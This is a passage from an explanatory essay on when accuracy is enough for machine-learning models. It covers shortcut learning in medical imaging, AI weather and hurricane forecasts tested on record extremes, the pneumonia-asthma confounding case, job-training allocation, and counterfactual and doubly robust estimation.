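Neither the priest nor the mark causes the outcome. The priest is the more reliable predictor because he visits when somebody is dying, and that would be much the same in another hospital or another year. The link between the mark and the disease depends on where somebody put the scanner. The mark predicts well inside one hospital as long as the scanners stay where they are, but a second hospital that bought the model would get nothing from the mark.

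The usual test of a model does not expose this shortcut. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* explains that developers typically split their examples at random into training and test sets. The mark is therefore correlated with the disease in both sets. A test could expose the shortcut if it used images in which the mark does not predict the disease, such as images from another hospital or the same images with the corner cropped out.

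In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) recounts a similar case with real X-rays. Zech and colleagues found that their neural network was picking up the word "portable" on the images. Hospitals tend to bring portable X-ray machines to patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department, so the word can help to predict disease even though it shows nothing about the patient's lungs. Rudin warns that such a model may become much less accurate when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment.

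### Weather forecasts from neural networks

Weather forecasting shows how useful a model can be even when nobody can follow how it works. Traditional forecasts come from physical models, which start from measurements of the atmosphere and use equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate what happens next. An AI weather model is a neural network fitted to decades of past weather, usually taken from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines old observations with a physical model. Given the state of the atmosphere at one moment, the network predicts the state six or twelve hours later, then starts again from its own prediction. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI weather models are 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physical models.

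The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the physical model that researchers most often use as a benchmark. In 2025 it also began issuing single AI forecasts, and then an AI *ensemble*, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of weather to expect. ECMWF reported that the AI ensemble beat physical models on many measures, by up to 20%. It kept its physical ensemble, which had a finer resolution (9 km, compared with 31 km for the AI ensemble), and upgraded both systems in May 2026.

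AI models have advanced especially fast in hurricane forecasting. The US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model, WeatherNext Cyclones, in its official forecasts in 2025. *Google DeepMind's Hurricane Forecast Model Provides a Whole Extra Day of Warning* (Lapointe, 2026) describes a study of the model in *Nature*. On average, the model provided more than 24 hours of extra lead time over other leading models, so its four-day forecast was about as good as their three-day forecast. In September 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported that DeepMind's forecasts of storm tracks that year had been more accurate than the Hurricane Center's own. A month later, the model correctly forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards the Florida Panhandle, when conventional models at first pointed to Louisiana. *How AI is transforming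 hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that it was less accurate about the storm's strength than the Center's blend of several models.

### Checking forecasts of record heat

Because the weather does not react to forecasts, researchers can test a new model on past weather, without a control group or randomisation. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts for 2022.

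Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physical ensemble with two AI ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, on forecasts of land temperature up to five days ahead. They counted a temperature as a record if it was above the highest value between 1979 and 2017 for the same place, month and time of day.

| | Physical ensemble | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | (baseline) | 21% | 24% |
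| Share of records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records that occurred for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |

The last row checks calibration for rare events. The number of records that occurred was 48% higher than the sum of the physical ensemble's probabilities. After a standard statistical correction, the physical ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models did. But the corrected forecasts predicted too many records, and their Brier score improved by only 14%.

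Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion six months earlier in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Wessel and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the kind of forecast each group tested. Physics World confirms that Zhang's group had studied only deterministic AI models, which give a single number, and was going on to test probabilistic ones.

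Suppose there is an 80% chance that tomorrow will reach 34°C and a 20% chance that it will reach 41°C, in a town where the record is 40°C. A deterministic AI model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 35.4°C, so it will never forecast a record in this situation, even if it has the odds right. A single run of a physical model produces one possible version of tomorrow, and will sometimes reach 41°C. Scoring forecasts only on days when a record was broken also favours forecasts that run high, because a forecaster who predicted a record every day would never miss one.

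*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) avoided the problem differently, by scoring the most informative probabilities that one could derive from the single-number forecasts. On that measure, AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, did best in most settings, including at record-breaking thresholds. This supports Wessel and colleagues' explanation, because the AI forecasts contained more information about extremes than was apparent from their raw values.

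The choice of "true" temperatures also matters, because most of the planet has no thermometer nearby and researchers use reconstructions instead. The ERA5 reconstruction contains 622,799 record temperatures for 2022 and ECMWF's operational one contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models in the comparison did their final training on the operational version. When they were scored against ERA5 instead, they lost much of their lead and did worse than the physical ensemble on some measures. They had partly learned the peculiarities of one dataset, much as an image model may learn the peculiarities of one scanner.

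Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 still improved the Brier score for records by 10% three days ahead and 19% twelve hours later, and GenCast by 7% and 16%. This makes the advantage convincing, but it was smaller than in the original comparison, so some of the original lead probably came from matching the reconstruction. The study covers one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since refined its physical ensemble.

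### Storms that the model has never seen

Temperature is easy in one respect, because it changes smoothly and there are many extremes to count. Tropical cyclones are rarer and more violent. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble on where cyclones go and how strong they get. For 41 storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the physical ensemble did in about 90% of cases, and GenCast did so in 78%. But both AI models tended to make the strongest winds too weak over short and intermediate forecast periods, and the physical ensemble came closer.

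AI models can also forecast storm tracks poorly when a storm behaves in a rare way. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, an early AI model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physical models overall, but did worse than them on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

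These comparisons cannot show whether a shortage of training examples is to blame, since strong or strangely behaved storms may be harder to forecast for other reasons. Sun and colleagues tested this directly by deciding what a model could learn from. They trained an AI model called FourCastNet on five versions of the weather from 1979 to 2015:

- the complete record;
- the record without any moment when pressure somewhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above;
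- the record with the same number of moments removed at random, but with all the strong cyclones kept;
- the record without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the record without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained each version five times from different random starting points, then tested them on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. These storms had pressures below 970 hectopascals. (The lower the pressure at the centre, the stronger the cyclone.)

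The models trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the strongest ones. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from the models trained on the complete or randomly reduced data reached Category 5, about a day late. In every forecast from the model trained without strong cyclones, Lee weakened at first, and its pressure never fell below 980 hectopascals in five days. The same thing happened across all 20 test storms. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken towards the range in that data.

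The model trained on randomly reduced data had lost just as much data and still did fairly well, so having less data does not explain the failure of the model trained without strong cyclones. That model matched the others at forecasting ordinary global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the strongest cyclones, so a forecaster who checked only those would not have found the problem.

Removing strong cyclones from a single ocean harmed the forecasts less. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms forecast that all 13 Category 5 storms there would intensify, and for three of them it did about as well as the version trained on the complete record. It had apparently learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way. They can have equally low pressure, but temperature differences between air masses drive them, whereas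 tropical cyclones get their energy from warm, moist air.

This may also explain why AI models can do well on record heat and badly on unprecedented cyclones. London's record temperature in July 2022 was new for London, but the training data contained many equally hot days in other places. A cyclone stronger than any in the training data has no such counterpart. Wessel and colleagues do not claim that AI models can extrapolate beyond everything in their training data, so their results do not contradict Sun's. FourCastNet is also an older, deterministic model. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share the problem but have not tested this.

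### What understanding the model is good for

If a model's forecasts are accurate and do not affect the outcome, a user may not need to know how the model works. Understanding it can still help people find shortcuts the model relies on, anticipate its failures, repair it and learn about the world.

A shortcut is easiest to find when the feature is in a part of the image that is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Rudin argues that the "portable" problem would never have gone unnoticed with a readable model, or even with an explanation added to an unreadable one. That is plausible for a printed word. If a map of the parts of the image that most affected the output highlights the corner, a doctor can see the problem immediately, because there is no lung there. The claim is less plausible if the shortcut overlaps the lungs, as it would if one scanner produced slightly darker images. Rudin also criticizes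 such maps for showing which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In one case, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same for the same picture.

Anticipating a failure takes knowledge of both the model and the world. If a technician can see that a model relies on the scanner mark, and knows that the scanners will swap places next month, the hospital can act before anything goes wrong. An accuracy test on the hospital's existing images would not have given that warning. Watts, in *Prediction, Causation, and Interpretation in Social Science*, objects that people often value interpretability as a stand-in for how well a model will do on new cases, and that it is better to test for that directly. Sun and colleagues did so by removing strong storms from FourCastNet's training data and checking how it performed, rather than by reading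 its weights.

They also tried a check closer to interpretability by testing whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical law. In a real cyclone, the force from the pressure difference between the centre and the edge roughly balances the forces from the rotation of the wind and the Earth. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre whether or not the model had been trained on strong cyclones, so the check could not distinguish the version that forecast Category 5 storms fairly well from the version that failed. Watts's advice is also limited, because people can test only for changes they have thought of. In the scanner example, examining the model would suggest swapping the scanners as a test.

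*When do we need interpretability?* (Peng, 2017) emphasises the use of interpretability for repair. Someone who wants to fix a machine by moving its levers has to know where the levers are. Rudin's work on New York City's electrical grid supports this. The project tried to predict failures from messy records, including accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. Switching between algorithms on a fixed dataset changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. Because the researchers could read the model, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

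Engineers can sometimes fix a model without examining its internals, though. DeepMind's earlier weather models predicted cyclone tracks well but intensity poorly. According to Lapointe, the team improved the intensity predictions by training on a specialist database of past cyclones. *WeatherNext 3* notes that forecasts inherit any biases in the reconstructed weather used for training, and adds satellite data and station measurements to address this. In both cases the engineers had to understand the training data and the forecasting problem, but they do not seem to have needed to know what individual parts of the network were doing.

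A weather model can also be a scientific instrument. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for storms that are physically possible but have never been observed. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and asked what small changes to the starting conditions would have turned it into something like Hurricane Sandy, which swung west into the US coast in 2012. Because a neural network is differentiable, they could calculate how a slight change in any input would alter the forecast. They adjusted the starting conditions step by step until the forecast storm followed a track like Sandy's. The forecast storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's.

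They found similar storms starting from four other hurricanes. An emergency planner could use such cases, and a meteorologist could study which features of the starting weather made the difference. But the result describes how the model's atmosphere behaves, and Sun's experiment gives reason for caution about how a model simulates storms unlike those in its training data. A sensible next test would be to run the altered starting conditions through a physical model.

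### Whether accuracy is enough

Shah argues that "judicious testing should be enough" to justify using a model that helps doctors treat patients. By his count, doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 drugs and do not fully know how most of them work, but trials have shown that the drugs are beneficial. Aspirin relieved pain for most of a century before anyone understood why. Demanding an explanation can also do harm, because a plausible explanation may be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials disproved it. On this view, choosing a less accurate model because people can read it means accepting avoidable mistakes.

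The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a drug trial measures what happens when doctors give the drug, while an accuracy test measures only whether forecasts come true. For a non-performative prediction, accuracy is what the user needs to know. But when doctors use a score to choose treatments, past treatment may have shaped the correlations the score relies on, and accuracy alone doesn't show that using the score helps.

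Rudin argues that high-stakes models should be readable and that this usually doesn't reduce accuracy. Rudin reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or blood pressure. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS. Using more factors also makes data-entry mistakes more likely. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one.

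Rudin proposes that nobody use an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce unreadable models to report how accurate readable ones are. Shah also wants the law to require causal explanations when a model automatically denies people bail, loans or job interviews. The real disagreement is over cases where people only need a good forecast or the unreadable model is clearly better.

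In 2018, Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Forecasting hurricane tracks now comes close to being one. The best AI models predict tracks more accurately than physical models, which rest on known equations but are far too large for a person to work through by hand. Rudin's proposed rule would permit the AI models, because it applies only when a readable alternative is equally good. The evidence about simple models comes mostly from tables of meaningful variables, which are very different from a map of the whole atmosphere.

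Peng argues that opacity is fine "until it's not". A user can quickly go from not caring how a model works to urgently needing to know why it went wrong. Rudin gives an example from the 2018 California wildfires, when a proprietary model from the company BreezoMeter, which Google was using, rated the air as "good – ideal air quality for outdoor activities". Other models showed dangerous pollution, and people were reporting ash on their cars. The forecast did not affect the smoke, so this was simply a failure of prediction. People could detect the error without understanding the model, by comparing it with other models and looking outside, but outsiders could not find out what had caused the error or whether it would happen again.

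Sun's experiment is evidence against relying on average accuracy alone. The version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones was accurate on average but failed on the storms that matter most. Another accuracy test, on strong storms, exposed the failure. That favours a stricter form of Shah's view, in which users trust a model only for the kinds of cases on which somebody has tested it. But users could not then trust a model on a truly unprecedented storm, because nobody could have tested it on storms of that kind.

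Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that not knowing why the DeepMind model gets the right answer "makes us a little uncomfortable". The National Hurricane Center deals with this by blending several AI and physical models, and leaves the official forecast to people. A forecaster who had only the version of FourCastNet without strong cyclones would have seen Hurricane Lee weaken in every run, with no sign of a mistake. A physical model that predicted strengthening would have given the forecaster a reason to doubt those runs.

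## When a prediction guides a decision: confounding by past decisions

A hurricane forecaster can use any pattern that lasts. A doctor who uses a risk score to choose a treatment has to be more careful, because some patterns in medical records come from earlier doctors' treatment choices. If a treatment worked well, the patients who most needed it may look the safest. A score learned from those records may then lead doctors to withhold the treatment from them.

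### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Treating low-risk patients at home is cheaper and more comfortable. It can also be safer, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) tested eight models using the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals in 23 states. About 11% of the patients died in hospital. Clinical experts chose 46 variables that might predict death, such as age, blood pressure, X-ray findings and a history of asthma. The researchers built the models from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a logistic regression (a standard method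 that adds up weighted risk factors), a neural network, a set of if-then rules, and a method that looked up the 400 most similar past patients.

To see which patients might safely stay at home, the researchers counted the deaths among the patients each model rated safest. Seven of the eight models could pick out a safest tenth, about 435 people, and at most two people in each of these groups had died. Among the 30% each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. The eight models' error rates were always within one percentage point of each other.

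Every patient in the data had been in hospital, so these results support sending the safest patients home only if patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Cooper and colleagues made this assumption explicitly and said that the models would need testing as aids to real decisions.

Patients with asthma show how the assumption can fail. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that applied rule learning to one of its pneumonia datasets. The program learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually put patients with asthma straight into intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher than other patients'.

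The project's most accurate models were neural networks, one of which had an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) The researchers reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it but could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, if hospitals also gave pregnant women with pneumonia especially aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk, and hospitals that followed its predictions might send pregnant women home.

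The researchers decided to go ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a model designed to be both accurate and readable. It has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

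Here p is the probability of death and β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one variable, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of variables and can be drawn as a coloured map. The pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

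The new model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and a doctor could see this on a graph. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may get care earlier or more aggressively, but they had not yet investigated. Neither paper reports how many patients with asthma went into intensive care, and the 46 variables do not include intensive care admission. The explanation is very plausible, but it came from people who knew how hospitals work and could not have come from the model.

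### The risk that nobody observed

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom have asthma. All the patients with asthma received intensive care, and none of the others did.

| | Deaths in the records | Risk without intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 20% |
| No asthma | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 10% |

A model fitted to these records gives patients with asthma a 5% risk and everyone else a 10% risk. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, and a test on more records from the same hospital would confirm them. The hospital then admits only patients whose predicted risk is above 8%. It sends the patients with asthma home, where 200 of them die instead of 50. Total deaths rise from 950 to 1,100.

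The hospital needed to know the risk under each action. For patients with asthma, P(death | do(intensive care)) is 5% and P(death | do(home)) is 20%, so intensive care prevents 15 deaths per 100 patients. The model's 5% was the risk with the care these patients usually got, and the new policy took that care away.

The 20% cannot come from the records, because every patient with asthma received intensive care. If intensive care made no difference and 5% of these patients would have died at home, the records would be the same, but sending them home would be the right decision. More records of the same kind or a better algorithm would not distinguish the two possibilities.

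Comparing patients who had intensive care with patients who did not would also be misleading. Their death rates are 5% and 10%, which suggests that intensive care prevents 5 deaths per 100 patients, but it prevents 15. Asthma affects both who gets intensive care and who is likely to die, so it confounds the comparison. This kind of confounding is common because doctors choose treatments partly by judging how much danger a patient is in.

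### Repairing the model

Doctors could spot the asthma problem in a readable model because they already knew that asthma makes a lung infection more dangerous. A fault is harder to see when the model matches what doctors expect. In the 2015 model, the risk of death rose with age and jumped at around 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though the jump may also be an artifact of how the model was fitted. A doctor who saw risk rising with age would have little reason to suspect that part of the rise came from differences in treatment.

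Once somebody has found the fault, they still have to decide what the prediction should be. Caruana and colleagues mention several possible repairs for a neural network. In the invented hospital, where the correct risk at home is 20%, those repairs would have the following results:

| Repair | Predicted risk for patients with asthma |
|---|---|
| Remove asthma from the list of variables | 9.5% |
| Fit the model without any patients who have asthma | 10% |
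| Record every patient with asthma as having died | 100% |

Removing asthma from the model's inputs gives everybody the average risk. In real data it may not even do that, because other variables can partly identify patients with asthma. The 46 variables included wheezing and chronic lung disease. Recording every patient with asthma as dead would get them all admitted, but the false 100% risk would not help a doctor decide which of two patients should get the last bed.

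In a readable model, an expert can redraw the asthma term. This is quicker and safer than retraining a neural network, but the expert still needs a source for the 20%, which might be medical knowledge, data from hospitals that treated such patients differently, or an experiment.

The most direct experiment would assign patients at random to hospital or home. Cooper and colleagues rejected it as unethical because it would send home some severely ill patients whose doctors would have admitted them. They suggested giving the model's predictions to a randomly chosen group of doctors instead. The model would be useful if more patients stayed at home and patients did at least as well as before.

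That trial would be easier to justify because doctors could overrule the model, but it could still miss the asthma problem. If doctors in the invented hospital always followed the policy, the overall death rate would rise from 9.5% to 11%. The trial would need about 6,400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A comparison of only the patients with asthma, whose death rate would rise from 5% to 20%, would need about 75 in each group. But somebody would have to think of checking those patients separately, and being able to read the model can give them that idea.

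### Job training for the unemployed

The pneumonia model made patients who needed treatment look safe. In job training, a prediction can make people who would benefit look hopeless.

Public employment services in several countries predict who is likely to remain unemployed for a long time. In Flanders, caseworkers have used these predictions to contact the people at highest risk first. Austria's employment service planned to divide people into those with good, middling and poor prospects, and to concentrate support on the middle group. Supporters of the Austrian plan argue that training is expensive and makes little difference to people who will soon find work anyway or who have very poor prospects.

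Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, object that nobody has shown that a high risk of unemployment means that training will not work. People with a high predicted risk may resemble people who got ineffective training in the past. Suppose an employment service has these records for 2,000 people:

| | Number who got training | Still unemployed, with training | Still unemployed, without training | Still unemployed overall |
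|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 high-risk people | 100 | 40% | 70% | 67% |
| 1,000 moderate-risk people | 500 | 30% | 40% | 35% |

An ordinary model predicts the last column. The high-risk group's 67% risk is high mainly because so few of its members got training. If the trained and untrained people in each row were otherwise alike, training reduced the risk by 30 percentage points in that group and only 10 in the other. A caseworker who sees the 67% may nevertheless conclude that training would be wasted.

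The service has 600 training places. With the old allocation, 1,020 people remained unemployed. That number rises to 1,040 if every place goes to the moderate-risk group and falls to 920 if every place goes to the high-risk group. When high-risk people get no places, 70% of them stay unemployed. The prediction of 67% then looks about right, and the service may take this as proof that training could not have helped them.

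Real data from Switzerland show a similar pattern. *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) reports that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, even though they stood to benefit the most. A service that gave up on these workers would be denying them training partly because earlier caseworkers had done the same.

The data come from people who registered as unemployed in 2003. Zezulka and Genin restricted the records to German-speaking cantons and made other exclusions, which left 64,296 people. They used half of these records to simulate different policies. Each person had entered one of six kinds of programme or none. Vocational training, computer courses and language courses reduced long-term unemployment the most, and the best programme reduced it by about 11 percentage points on average. Job search programmes and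 employment programmes seemed to raise it by two to three points.

They then simulated two ways of deciding who got first choice of places. The Flemish-style policy started with people at the highest risk, and the Austrian-style policy started with those between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk. When each person in turn got the available programme with the best estimated effect, both policies left 38.6% of people in long-term unemployment, so putting high-risk people last was no more efficient. The gap between women and men was also slightly larger under the Austrian-style policy, at 3.4 percentage points compared with 3.2.

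Choosing programmes by their estimated effect on each person made more difference than the order of the queue. It reduced long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points compared with assigning people to available programmes at random. With five times as many places, the reduction was about 3.7 points.

The simulation also shows that adjusting predictions for fairness can widen the gap in outcomes. In the original data, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed. Zezulka and Genin adjusted the risk scores to meet a common fairness standard called equal opportunity, which here requires the model to identify the same share of future long-term unemployed among women as among men. The adjustment lowered women's predicted risks, which moved them down the queue. Under the Flemish-style policy, the gap in long-term unemployment between women and men was 4.1 percentage points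 with the adjusted scores and 3.2 without the adjustment.

These gains are simulated, and the real ones may be smaller. The study does not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects. It also appears to use the same estimates to choose each person's programme and to calculate the result. If so, the study will choose programmes that look good for someone by chance and then count them as successes. This affects the comparison between the two queues less, because both policies use the same estimates.

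### Knowing who will fail and knowing what would help

Even a perfect forecast may not show which kind of help to offer. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) considers a college that wants fewer students to drop out. Midterm grades may predict dropping out very well, but a student with poor grades may need calculus tutoring, or may understand calculus and be working too many hours to pay the rent.

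In their simplest model, a student succeeds only if two conditions hold. Suppose a quarter of students lack money, a quarter lack the necessary mathematics, and the two problems are independent. Of 1,600 students, 300 lack only money, 300 lack only mathematics and 100 lack both. The college can give each student financial aid or tutoring, but not both.

If the college knows which 700 students will drop out, but not why, it can tutor all of them and save the 300 who lack only mathematics. Suppose it instead knows only which students lack money. That information predicts dropping out less accurately, because it misses everyone whose only problem is mathematics. But the college can give aid to the 400 who lack money and tutor the other 1,200, which saves 600 students. If each student saved is worth 10 units and each act of help costs 1, the net benefit is 2,300 units with the perfect forecast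 and 4,400 when the college knows who lacks money.

Liu and colleagues prove a more general result for outcomes that depend on yes-or-no conditions. Unless a single action is decisive for the outcome, predicting the outcome is never the most useful measurement for choosing an action. They assume that the college already knows how each action affects each student's problem. Real colleges often don't know this, so they also have to estimate the effects.

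### Estimating the outcome under each action

A *counterfactual prediction* estimates what the outcome would be under each action that could be taken. Let Y¹ be a person's outcome with training and Y⁰ the same person's outcome without it. Let D be 1 if the person gets training and 0 if not. The outcome that actually occurs is

Y = D × Y¹ + (1 − D) × Y⁰

Only one of Y¹ and Y⁰ occurs for each person, so no one can fully check an individual counterfactual prediction. An ordinary model predicts Y, which mixes the two according to who got training in the past. In the invented employment records, the 67% for high-risk people is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 70%. This figure goes out of date as soon as the service changes who gets training, even if the training works as before. Zezulka and Genin argue that a caseworker should see estimates of both Y¹ and Y⁰.

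Sometimes ordinary records are enough to estimate both. If X stands for what the records show about a person, one can estimate the average of Y¹ among people with the same X from those who got training, and the average of Y⁰ from those who did not. This works under three main assumptions:

- The records include every common cause of the decision and the outcome.
- Among people with each value of X, some got each action.
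- Each action has the same effect under the new policy as it had in the records.

The assumption about common causes fails if a doctor admits a patient who looks dreadful and nobody records how the patient looked. Admitted patients will then be sicker than their records indicate, and hospital care will seem less effective than it is. Recording more about how people made the decision helps. The Swiss data include caseworkers' assessments of their clients' prospects, and Zezulka and Genin consider information about caseworkers especially important to making the assumption plausible. They also cite research that found that the Swiss assignments were about as good as random. But no test on the records alone can prove that they include every common cause.

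The assumption that some people in each group got each action is easier to check, at least for broad groups. It fails in the invented hospital, because no patient with asthma went home, but holds in the invented employment service, where 100 high-risk people got training. Dividing people by many variables makes the groups small, however. A service may have trained many women and many older workers but no older women with a particular work history. An algorithm will usually still give a prediction for these women by extrapolating from other people.

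The effects of an action can change when many more people receive it. Suppose a course teaches people to write better applications, and its graduates get jobs that other applicants would have got. A small trial would find a large benefit to the graduates, but if everyone took the course, there might be no benefit. Zezulka and Genin assume in their simulations that effects stay the same, even when they multiply the number of places by five. They also assume that the new policy does not change what kinds of people become unemployed.

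Even telling people a counterfactual prediction might change the outcomes under each action. Zezulka and Genin imagine doctors who become complacent and give worse care after hearing that a patient would do well in hospital. Zezulka and Genin think this is usually a minor problem if the person who decides on the treatment does not also provide it. Those roles are more often separate in an employment office than in a hospital.

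### Combining two imperfect models

Until recently, most methods estimated the average effect of an action on a whole population, which does not show which person to treat. Newer methods estimate how the effect varies between people. The Swiss study used one of these, called doubly robust machine learning. To estimate outcomes with training, an analyst fits two models. One predicts m, the risk of staying unemployed if a person gets training. The other predicts e, the probability that a person like this gets training. The analyst then calculates a score for each person:

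m + (D / e) × (Y − m)

D is 0 for people who did not get training, so their score is m. For people who did, the extra term corrects m using their actual outcome. Dividing by e gives more weight to people who got training when similar people rarely did.

Suppose a group of similar people have a true risk of 40% with training, but the outcome model wrongly predicts 50%. One in five of them got training. The 80% who did not get training each have a score of 0.5. Trained people who stayed unemployed have a score of 0.5 + 0.5/0.2 = 3, and trained people who found work have a score of 0.5 − 0.5/0.2 = −2. The average is

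0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−2)) = 0.4

The method recovers the correct 40% even though the outcome model was wrong. It would also have worked if the outcome model had been right and the estimate of e wrong, which is why statisticians call it doubly robust. Repeating the calculation for people without training gives the figure to compare with the 40%, and another model can then estimate how the difference varies with age, education and other characteristics.

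The method still needs the assumptions. If motivated people are more likely to get training and the records do not measure motivation, both models can be wrong. If only one person in a thousand got training, that person's outcome counts a thousand times, so the estimate depends heavily on luck. For patients with asthma, e, the probability of being sent home, is zero, so the calculation is impossible.

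### Randomisation and sensitivity analysis

Randomising the action deals with both measured and unmeasured common causes, and it ensures that some people of every kind get each action. An employment service with more applicants than places could allocate some places by lottery, which is easier to defend than sending pneumonia patients home at random. A hospital could randomise only patients whose doctors are unsure whether to admit them. That trial would show what happens to borderline patients, but it would provide no evidence about patients with asthma if doctors were always sure those patients needed intensive care. Zezulka and Genin recommend building some randomisation into policies that use algorithms so that people can evaluate the policies later.

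When randomisation is impossible, a *sensitivity analysis* shows how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose caseworkers in the invented employment records preferred motivated people, so that 70% of those who got training were motivated, compared with 40% of the rest. If motivation lowers the risk of staying unemployed by δ percentage points, it accounts for 0.3 × δ points of the apparent benefit of training.

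Among moderate-risk people, the apparent benefit was 10 points. Motivation would explain all of it if δ were 33, which is large but possible. Among high-risk people, the benefit was 30 points, so δ would have to be 100, meaning that motivated people would be certain to find a job and unmotivated people certain not to. The evidence that training helps is therefore much stronger for high-risk people, unless caseworkers selected them for motivation even more strictly than they selected moderate-risk people.

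The same approach, applied to the pneumonia records without further assumptions, puts the risk of death at home for patients with asthma anywhere from 0% to 100%. Intensive care could be doing anything from raising their risk by 5 percentage points to lowering it by 95. If untreated patients with asthma are at least as likely to die as other pneumonia patients, their risk at home is at least 10%, and intensive care lowers it by at least 5 points. Doctors who are confident in that assumption may have enough reason to admit these patients, even though nobody knows the exact number.

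### Predicting from predictions

Sometimes an organisation wants to know the effect of the prediction itself, rather than of a treatment or a course, perhaps because it plans to replace one model with another. A bank's risk score, for example, may affect the interest rate, the size of the loan and how closely staff watch the account, and the bank may not have recorded all of these.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when existing records are enough to estimate this effect. Let x be a person's features, ŷ the prediction that the person received and Y the outcome. They want to find

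M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | x, do(ŷ)]

The response function gives the average outcome for people with features x if somebody set their prediction to ŷ. It can differ from one kind of person to another. If a bank knew this function, it could calculate what would happen under a new model before using that model on anybody.

If the bank ignores how its predictions affect risk, its forecasts get worse when it changes models. Suppose each extra point of predicted risk adds α points to the actual risk. Changing models then increases the mean squared error by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. If α is 0.5 and the predictions differ by 20 percentage points, the increase is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01.

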